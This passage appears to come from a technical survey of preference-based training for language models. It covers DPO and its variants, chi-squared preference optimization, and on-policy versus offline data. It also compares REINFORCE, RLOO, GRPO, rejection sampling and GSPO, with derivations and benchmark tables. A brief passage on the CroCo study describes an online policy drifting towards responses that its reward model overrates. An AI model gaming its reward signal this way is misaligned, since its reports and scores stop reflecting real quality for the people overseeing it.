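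Binary classifier optimization keeps the ordinary logarithmic loss and replaces z with a threshold δ. For any pair, the sum of its losses on the two responses is an upper bound on DPO's loss, because σ(a + b) is never smaller than σ(a)·σ(b). Sun and colleagues made the same change to reward models when they split each comparison into a winner and a loser.

#### Several responses at once

Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings by substituting the implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce model. Instead of a ranking, InfoNCA uses numerical scores for K responses, which it converts into target probabilities with a softmax. It then trains the policy so that a softmax of its implicit rewards matches these targets. In the example, the target for D is 0.64, which is also the probability that people pick it as the best of the four. At β = 1, the match is exact when the log-ratios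 differ by the same amounts as the rewards, which makes the policy equal to π*.

With the scores, the model can learn that D is only slightly better than C but much better than A. Training only on pairs of best and worst responses discards this information. The scores must have a meaningful scale, however, because doubling them all changes the targets and therefore the policy.

### Why a good classifier can generate badly

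DPO's loss on pairs constrains only the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of C with A. A margin of 2 requires the policy to produce C 3.7 times as often as A. Probabilities of 0.47 for C and 0.13 for A satisfy this, but so do 0.10 and 0.03. In the second case, C has lost half its original probability even though it is the preferred response, and other responses have a total probability of 0.87. The loss is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

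*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) considers an extreme case where the preferred response always wins. Any policy that never produces the rejected response then minimises DPO's loss, however it divides its probability between the preferred response and one missing from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO likewise controls the ratio of probabilities within a pair but not the probability of each response. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimise IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model, because it can put some of its probability on a response outside the comparisons.

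A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. B beats A 73 per cent of the time, but the optimal policy at β = 1 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.17 because C and D are better than B. The fall is harmful when the probability moves to responses that nobody has judged.

Accuracy on fixed pairs can also be misleading because the classifier measures changes from the reference model. It ranks a pair correctly when training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, even if the policy still produces the loser more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this can happen even at zero IPO loss. The reference model produces A, the worse response, four times as often as D. At β = 1, IPO's margin of 0.5 reduces that ratio only to 2.4, so a policy that has fitted the comparison perfectly still produces A more often.

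Tang and colleagues found a similar split in 2024 when they compared training on fixed data with training on fresh samples. Policies trained on fixed data were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses. A test on stored pairs doesn't cover most of the responses a model generates.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this gap to the first few tokens of a response. DPO gives every token's log-ratio equal weight, so a model can classify two long responses correctly from their later tokens without learning which opening is better. When the model generates a response, a bad opening affects everything after it.

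To measure this, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 pairs of responses at various points, had language models complete each prefix several times, and scored the completions. The gap in quality appeared early and grew more slowly as the prefixes got longer. They therefore propose cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. The original preference still held for 91 to 98 per cent of the shortened pairs.

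They tested the change on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. For two models trained on existing comparisons, the corrected win rate rose from 12.9 to 24.7 per cent and from 16.9 to 28.4 per cent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on its own responses, it rose only from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent. That model's uncorrected win rate fell from 63.3 to 58.2 per cent, and its score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 36.3 to 29.1. Shortening also removes differences in length that DPO could otherwise learn from, so better openings may not explain the whole gain.

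### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO uses the same KL penalty as RLHF. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues prove that this penalty is too weak when the comparisons cover some responses poorly. The possible error in the fitted rewards grows with the square root of the policy's coverage coefficient C, but the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making a response 1,000 times as likely therefore adds 6.9 nats each time the policy produces it.

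Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes how DPO converts probabilities into rewards. With z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it replaces log z by the link function

φ(z) = z + log z

and leaves the rest of the loss almost unchanged. The new term z corresponds to a penalty on the χ² divergence, which InferenceTimePessimism also uses to limit the harm from wrong scores. Without the logarithm, the optimal policy could give some responses zero probability, and the formula that recovers rewards from the policy would no longer hold. The algorithm also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

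Under DPO, a response's probability grows exponentially with its fitted reward. Under χPO, it grows roughly linearly once z is above 1. If rewards range from 0 to R, DPO's optimum can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model, while χPO's limit is about 1 + R/β, apart from constant factors. For R = 3 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 403 and 7.

In the earlier example with the worthless response E, if DPO fits the same faulty rewards at β = 1, its policy is the KL-regularized optimum, which returns E 82 per cent of the time. χPO's policy returns E 0.8 per cent of the time and has a mean true reward of 1.50. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the mean to 2.47, well above 1.44, the most a KL penalty can achieve here.

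#### A case with missing comparisons

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner may be unable to tell from the data which of two rare responses is good. The reference model gives a safe response with a reward of ½ half the time, a worthless response nearly half the time, and each of the two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The learner knows that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrong.

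For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the bad rare response 96 per cent of the probability and cuts the safe one from 50 to 4 per cent. Every response in the dataset becomes less likely, including the one that won its comparisons. With the same wrong guess and β of about 0.03, χPO gives the safe response 99 per cent and the bad one less than 1. A larger β helps DPO in this simple problem, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder one in which no value of β works. They also prove that adding an ordinary supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, does not give the same protection for general models.

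#### The guarantee and the measurements

With a suitable β, χPO achieves the √(C/n) bound described earlier, where C measures the coverage of the target policy alone. DPO's performance depends on the worst coverage among all policies the model could represent, even if the comparisons cover the target well.

The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the χ²-regularized optimum. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), about 403 for R = 3, because the size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate when people almost always choose the same response. The best β depends on C, which developers rarely know, and setting β without knowing C weakens the bound to C/√n. Huang and colleagues prove that when no single set of rewards can represent people's preferences, good coverage of the best policy isn't enough for any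 algorithm to guarantee a good result.

χPO was tested by training a Pythia model with about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
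| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform about equally well. χPO does better when training is too long or β is too low, so it mainly protects against poor settings. That protection is partial, since its win rate at β = 0.05 also fell by the fourth pass. These results are preliminary and cover only one small model and one task.

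### Fixed comparisons or fresh samples

Another remedy for poor coverage is to collect comparisons of the policy's current responses. In on-policy DPO, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the better one, and the developer updates the policy and repeats the process. This makes DPO somewhat less simple, because training again involves generating text and running a second model.

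Early results differed on whether DPO, which trains on fixed data, could match PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO, but Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that well-tuned PPO did better across a range of tasks, including competitive programming. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with 28 per cent ties. Comparisons of PPO with DPO don't isolate the effect of fixed data, because PPO uses a separate reward model and a different loss as well as fresh samples.

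Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling more carefully. Training on fresh samples did better than training on fixed data at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data fully explained the gap.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Comparisons of the initial model's responses contain little information about good responses that it rarely produces. Training on a first batch of comparisons moves the model towards the target policy, so it produces such responses more often and the next batch is more informative. Each round thus improves coverage for the next, without any special exploration.

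One theoretical analysis shows that learning from a fixed dataset can require about C/ε² comparisons, where C is a coverage coefficient and ε is the target error, while on-policy DPO needs about C·log(1/ε). If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the fixed dataset requires 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO requires 2,300, apart from constant factors. With on-policy DPO, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by label noise, and only larger batches lower that floor. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy that is linear in known features, and a judge that reports people's true preferences.

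Kim and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, including one on Reddit summaries in which they trained a small Pythia model with five rounds of on-policy DPO, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The off-policy version made five passes over the first round's data. On-policy training kept improving the model, while off-policy training stopped helping early and made the model worse after the first pass. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, because the on-policy version was trained on five times as many different comparisons. A third version, trained on five new batches from the initial model, would have separated the two effects.

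A second experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested three losses. Preference distillation trains on the reward model's estimated probability that one response is better, instead of on a single winner. REBEL fits the difference between the two rewards with a squared loss. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 32.0 per cent before training.

| Loss | Off-policy | On-policy, round 1 | On-policy, round 3 | On-policy, round 5 |
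|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% (3 passes) | 39.8% | 45.4% | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% (3 passes) | 37.9% | 44.0% | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% (5 passes) | 40.8% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Fresh samples helped with all three losses, but DPO gained the least. It scored 4.2 points higher with them than with off-policy training when the length correction was applied, and 2.4 points higher without it. Off-policy DPO did slightly better on some tests of general ability, such as TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5). REBEL declined after the third round, so fresh samples do not guarantee steady improvement.

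*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the opposite. With the same Skywork reward model, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes online DPO's failure to a feedback loop, in which the policy keeps moving towards responses that the reward model overrates. Offline DPO avoids this loop because the reward model labels a fixed set of responses.

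That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kim and colleagues also used separate reward models and saw fresh samples help. The reward model may have been less reliable for the languages and responses in *CroCo*, or the online training may have been badly tuned. If the online policy was exploiting the reward model, its reward score would have risen while quality fell. We cannot tell from a flat result alone whether this happened or the policy learned very little. On balance, the controlled evidence favours fresh samples when the judge remains accurate on them, but the gain varies widely.

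The benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain when the judge is a reward model trained on the same fixed comparisons. Its labels contain no new information about what people want, so Kim and colleagues' theory, which assumes a judge with access to true preferences, doesn't fully apply. Swamy and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that judging a response is often a simpler task to learn than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn a good rule from limited comparisons, and training against it restricts the search to policies that do well under such simple rules. DPO has to learn the more complicated task directly. On this account, fresh samples should help most when good answers are easy to recognise but hard to write, and hardly at all when writing them is just as easy.

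## Policy gradients on whole responses

A policy gradient method uses the score of every response it samples. It makes responses that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the difference. By contrast, rejection sampling fine-tuning discards responses that don't score high enough, and DPO learns only which of two responses is better.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

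Each of these methods samples k responses to a prompt from the current policy and changes the model's weights in the direction

(1/k)·Σ_i A_i·∇log π(y_i|x)

where A_i is the advantage of response i. This is the whole-response gradient from earlier, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. The methods differ in how they calculate it.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, subtracts a baseline from the reward. A simple baseline is the average of all rewards since training began, which requires sampling only one response per prompt. But this average is the same for every prompt, so a mediocre response to an easy prompt can get a positive advantage while the best response to a hard prompt gets a negative one.

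RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), from Kool and colleagues in 2019, compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards)/(k − 1)

The baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

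A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

GRPO also clips each token's probability ratio, as PPO does, and often includes a KL penalty.

Suppose the model in the four-response example samples A, B, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reward | REINFORCE, no baseline | RLOO | GRPO | Train on the top one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
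| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1 |

Suppose a model samples four responses to a prompt: A with reward 0, B twice with reward 1 each time, and C with reward 2. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, which is 1.33 for A, 1 for each B and 0.67 for C. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 1 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.71. REINFORCE without a baseline raises the probability of B twice, although B is only average for this prompt. Training on only the top response makes C more likely but ignores the evidence that A is worse than B.

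RLOO's advantage equals the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by k/(k − 1), so the only real difference from GRPO's advantage is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the four rewards were 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, RLOO's advantages for the lowest and highest would shrink to ±0.013, while GRPO's would still be ±1.41. Dividing is convenient when the unit of reward is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model. But when the responses are about equally good, it magnifies differences that may be noise. If the rewards are all equal, both methods give every response an advantage of zero, and the prompt contributes nothing.

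### One action against many

Most of the early evidence that these simple methods could replace PPO comes from experiments that Ahmadian and colleagues ran in 2024. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, and on Anthropic's dialogue data. They trained Llama-7B on the dialogue data only. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer.

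| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four responses per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, two responses per prompt | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
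| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Comparing REINFORCE with the token-level policy gradient is the cleanest test of the single-action view. Neither uses clipping or bootstrapping, but the token-level method trains an extra network, the critic, as its baseline. REINFORCE led by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points if the two results are independent, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the extra network helped.

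The comparison with PPO is much less convincing. On the dialogue data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers of 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Answers of a single short sentence suggest that the PPO training run went wrong, so RLOO's 32-point lead is weak evidence about how well-tuned PPO would perform. In the mathematics experiments described below, PPO came within four points of GRPO.

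RLOO also beat RAFT, which trains on the best response to each prompt, when both used the same number of samples. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO with two responses won 61.3 per cent of comparisons and RAFT with four won 59.5. When Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. Such errors can easily change which response ranks first, and RAFT then trains on the wrong one with full weight, whereas RLOO still uses the rest of the group.

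A strong KL penalty caused a similar problem. It changed the ranking of the samples, and RAFT then got a lower reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, GPT-4 was the only judge, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimization. Most later comparisons use mathematics problems and a verifier, which removes the doubt about the judge but limits the comparison to problems with checkable answers.

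### What each method maximises when answers are right or wrong

A verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward for a prompt x is then p, the probability that the policy answers it correctly, which is the sum of π(y|x) over all correct responses y. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that the choice of advantage determines which increasing function of p training maximises.

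For REINFORCE, the gradient identity gives

E[ r·∇log π(y|x) ] = ∇p

so it maximises p itself. RLOO does the same, because its baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

Rejection sampling averages ∇log π over correct responses only. The probability of sampling a particular response, given that it is correct, is π(y|x)/p. The expected update is therefore

E[ ∇log π(y|x) | correct ] = ∇p/p = ∇log p

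so it maximises log p.

In a large group, GRPO's mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean has no effect on the expected gradient, which leaves

∇p/√(p(1−p)) = ∇( 2·arcsin √p )

so GRPO maximises the arcsine of √p.

On a single prompt, all of these methods update the model in the same direction, ∇p, and differ only in the factor that multiplies it. The table shows this factor for each method. The columns for groups of eight follow from Davis and Recht's general formula.

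| Success probability p | REINFORCE, RLOO | Rejection sampling, large group | Rejection sampling, group of 8 | GRPO, large group | GRPO, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The update depends on ∇p as well as on this factor, and ∇p is small when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If a single logit determined whether the model answered correctly, ∇p would be p(1−p). For large groups, REINFORCE would then push that logit by 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 at the three success probabilities, rejection sampling by 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, and GRPO by 0.22, 0.50 and 0.22. REINFORCE therefore concentrates on prompts that the model gets right about half the time, GRPO does so less strongly, and rejection sampling concentrates on hard prompts.

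These differences matter when raising the success probability on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose an update would raise the probability on a hard prompt from 5 to 10 per cent and lower it on an easy prompt from 95 to 85 per cent. REINFORCE's objective, the sum of the two probabilities, would fall by 0.05, and GRPO's would fall by 0.15. The objective for rejection sampling, the sum of their logarithms, would rise by 0.58.

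The objectives differ less when groups are small. Rejection sampling's factor is (1 − (1−p)^k)/p, which cannot exceed k because a hard prompt usually produces no correct response to train on. Maximising log p exactly would require sampling until there were a fixed number of correct responses. With groups of four, GRPO's factor stays between 1.6 and 1.75 at every success probability, so its objective is almost the same as RLOO's. A pipeline that pools all correct responses, instead of averaging them for each prompt, gives easy prompts more weight and so maximises p again.

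Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited training would answer every solvable prompt correctly under any of them. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. The functions are also easy to change. For instance, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which puts even more weight on very hard and very easy prompts.

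### Is GRPO filtered supervised training?

Rejection sampling and GRPO follow the same gradient with different weights, which raises the question of whether GRPO is anything more than supervised training on filtered samples. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that it is not. Their derivation starts from GRPO's full objective and simplifies it in four steps:

1. They drop the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect on performance.
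2. They assume that every token's probability ratio stays inside the clipping range, so clipping never applies.
3. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the advantage moves outside the sum over tokens.
4. The verifier gives only two rewards, so all the correct responses in a group share one positive advantage and all the incorrect ones share one negative advantage.

The remaining objective raises the log-probability of correct responses with one weight and lowers that of incorrect responses with another. If one response in four is correct, GRPO's weights are 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Samineni and colleagues replace these weights with +1 and −1 and skip prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. They call this method filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

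The algebra is sound under these assumptions, but the name is debatable because ordinary supervised training never directly lowers the probability of a response. Raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of incorrect ones, with fresh samples from the current policy, is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. The derivation shows that GRPO's update does not depend on the order of the tokens or on the value of partial responses, as one would expect of a bandit method.

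Samineni and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows test accuracy, which helps show whether the exact weights matter in practice.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct and incorrect responses, equal weights | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
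| Correct responses only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Incorrect responses only | 55.3% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

Almost every method works on GSM8K, including training only on incorrect responses. The methods differ more on Countdown. There, the larger model lost 5.5 points when equal weights replaced GRPO's and another 12.3 when the incorrect responses were also removed, although the smaller model did best with correct responses alone. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, GRPO, PPO and the equal-weight version finished within two points of each other on GSM8K. These results support the claim that GRPO and the filtered version perform similarly on easy mathematics, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's result on Countdown is a reason not to extend that claim to every task.

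The derivation also helps explain why GRPO tends to produce longer responses. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. On Countdown, incorrect responses eventually grew much longer under GRPO and under the equal-weight version, but not when Samineni and colleagues trained only on correct responses. Longer reasoning during GRPO training is therefore not by itself a sign of better reasoning.

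#### Which part of GRPO helps

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, instead added parts of GRPO to simpler methods. RAFT++ trains only on correct responses but adds PPO's per-token ratios and clipping. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. In each round, they drew 1,024 prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four responses to each. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

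| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 48.8% | – |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models, so most of GRPO's gain was achievable without learning from incorrect responses. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it.

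Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. Raising the probability of the sampled correct responses takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions that the program did not sample. Lowering the probability of an incorrect response instead frees probability for all the alternatives. Loosening the upper limit on the probability ratio lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in one update. Consistent with this explanation, doing so kept entropy higher and improved the later stages of RAFT++ on the Llama model.

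Training on incorrect responses can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE has no baseline and uses rewards of +1 and −1, so when all four responses to a prompt are incorrect, the update lowers the probability of each without showing the model what to do instead. Removing such prompts helped more than any other single change. Removing prompts with only correct responses did little, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores prompts with only incorrect responses.

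One of the paper's own results fits poorly with this conclusion. Subtracting the group mean also gives those prompts a weight of zero, yet this change alone did not improve the training reward and increased the divergence from the initial policy. The experiments show that dropping those prompts helps REINFORCE when it has no baseline, but they leave some doubt about why GRPO works.

Xiong and colleagues also disagree with Ahmadian and colleagues about clipping. They found that adding probability ratios to RAFT without clipping made it worse than plain RAFT. They suggest that even if clipping is rare, it happens when a ratio is far from 1, where an unlimited update does the most damage. Both findings can be right, since the need for clipping depends on how far the policy moves before the program draws new samples.

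### A controlled comparison with rejection sampling

In all of these experiments, the filtered methods drew fresh samples from the current policy throughout training. Ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning often samples just once, which takes less compute. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared this version with GRPO using the same prompts and verifier, and registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before any training run.

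The task was a synthetic counting puzzle. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers, a few filters such as "keep the even ones", sometimes some arithmetic, and a final operation such as a sum or a median. The answer is one integer, so a program can check it exactly. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by adjusting a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). There were three sets of training prompts:

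- The easy set had 100 problems that the base model usually solved.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts.

For rejection sampling, Chaudhry generated 192 responses to each prompt with the base model and fine-tuned it on all the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each using eight new responses to each of eight prompts. Both methods therefore had 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed sets, but rejection sampling had only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each set and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single published recipe. Any bias from tuning should favour rejection sampling.

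The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most likely token, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3 per cent.

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead over one round | 8.4 points | 9.2 points | 10.9 points |

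Rejection sampling barely changed the base model's accuracy, so GRPO's lead over rejection sampling is about as large as its improvement over the base model. Most of that improvement came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0 per cent of the hard test problems, models trained by rejection sampling solved 23.3 to 29.7 per cent, and models trained by GRPO solved 40.7 to 58.0 per cent.

Chaudhry predicted that curating the prompts would give rejection sampling most of GRPO's advantage. GRPO already discards any group in which all eight responses are correct or all are incorrect, so giving rejection sampling only the informative prompts should have narrowed the gap. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the mixed set. Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO, because it was already discarding the uninformative groups. On the mixed set, the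 share of groups it discarded rose from about 28 per cent at the start of training to about 65 per cent at the end.

Fresh samples helped more. In the three-round version, the second and third rounds used responses from the latest model, which added 3.2 points, or about 30 per cent of GRPO's lead on the curated prompts. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes of the remaining 7.7 points, which include learning from incorrect responses, sampling from the current policy 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate and more responses.

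GRPO made the model more reliable but did not measurably enlarge the set of problems it could solve. With random sampling, the success rate of single attempts rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70.1 and 77.1 per cent. But when each model had 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0 per cent and the GRPO models 95.7 to 96.7 per cent. With only 100 problems, that small decline could be chance. The base model's score also left almost no room for improvement, so the test could hardly have detected new abilities.

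Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored correctness. Random rewards reduced accuracy to 47.7 per cent, and rewarding any response with a clearly stated final answer gave 63.7 per cent, so neither control reproduced GRPO's improvement. However, the second control raised the success rate of single random attempts to 60.3 per cent, while the versions of rejection sampling reached only 51.2 to 58.5 per cent. Rejection sampling's gains on that measure may therefore come largely from better formatting.

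The main complication is that GRPO's models wrote longer answers and more often hit the 4,352-token limit, which counted as a failure and so worked against GRPO. Even if every cut-off answer from rejection sampling had been correct and every cut-off answer from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a second test set with longer and harder problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 per cent of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

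The study covers one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and three runs of each main version. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed prompts, and the three-round version, after seeing the first test results. Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but not with the 3.2 points gained from extra rounds. The study's version of rejection sampling put no limit on the number of responses per prompt, a known weakness. Only 595 of the 7,961 responses in the mixed dataset came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most.

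Chaudhry's results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues, whose filtered methods sampled from the current policy in every round. Xiong and colleagues also had thousands of times as many problems. Together, the experiments suggest that training on correct responses can come close to GRPO when the responses come from the current policy and there are many prompts, but falls well behind when a developer samples once from the base model and trains repeatedly on about 100 prompts. Nobody has yet tested rejection sampling with a new draw at every step on Chaudhry's task, which would show whether fresh samples close the gap there.

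### One probability ratio per response

GRPO treats a response as one action when it assigns the advantage but not when it reuses data. Like PPO, it then uses a separate probability ratio for every token. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses one ratio for the whole response:

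s = ( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) )^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a two-token response has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, GRPO weights the two tokens' gradients by 1.2 and 0.8, while GSPO weights both by 0.98. Clipping also applies to the response as a whole, so the update either uses all of its tokens or none.

In the earlier example of a 500-token response whose token ratios are all 1.01, the response is 145 times as likely as before, yet no token reaches PPO's limit of 1.2. GSPO's ratio for the response is 1.01, which is above the upper limit of 1.0004 in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. If the response has a positive advantage, it therefore contributes nothing to the GSPO update. Under this limit, a 500-token response can become about 1.22 times as likely, which is close to what PPO allows for a single token. A 5,000-token response can become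 7.4 times as likely, so the same limit allows larger changes to longer responses.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, and Lambert gives the same rationale. Zheng and colleagues also argue that GRPO's ratios can't correct for the change in policy because each one depends on a single sampled token. This more technical argument is less persuasive, since such a weight can be correct on average even for a single sample. GSPO's ratio is also inexact. The exact ratio in the example is 145, and *VESPO* (2026) points out that taking the root to control the variance biases the estimate.

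The practical case for GSPO is stronger, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks (the experts) for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10 per cent of the experts that processed a given response. This made the probabilities of individual tokens fluctuate, and GRPO did not train properly unless the program stored and reused the old choice of experts. The probability of the whole response was much steadier, so GSPO didn't need this workaround. It also reached higher accuracy on mathematics and programming benchmarks than GRPO did with the workaround, using the same amount of computation. These are the developers' own results on one model, though they also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models they released.

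GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though clipping removed about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. In a test on a model of the same type, a version of GSPO that kept the clipping but didn't use the ratio as a weight learned almost exactly as fast as the full method. This result is preliminary, but it implies that GSPO works because it skips responses whose probability has already changed too much, rather than because it reweights the others more accurately.

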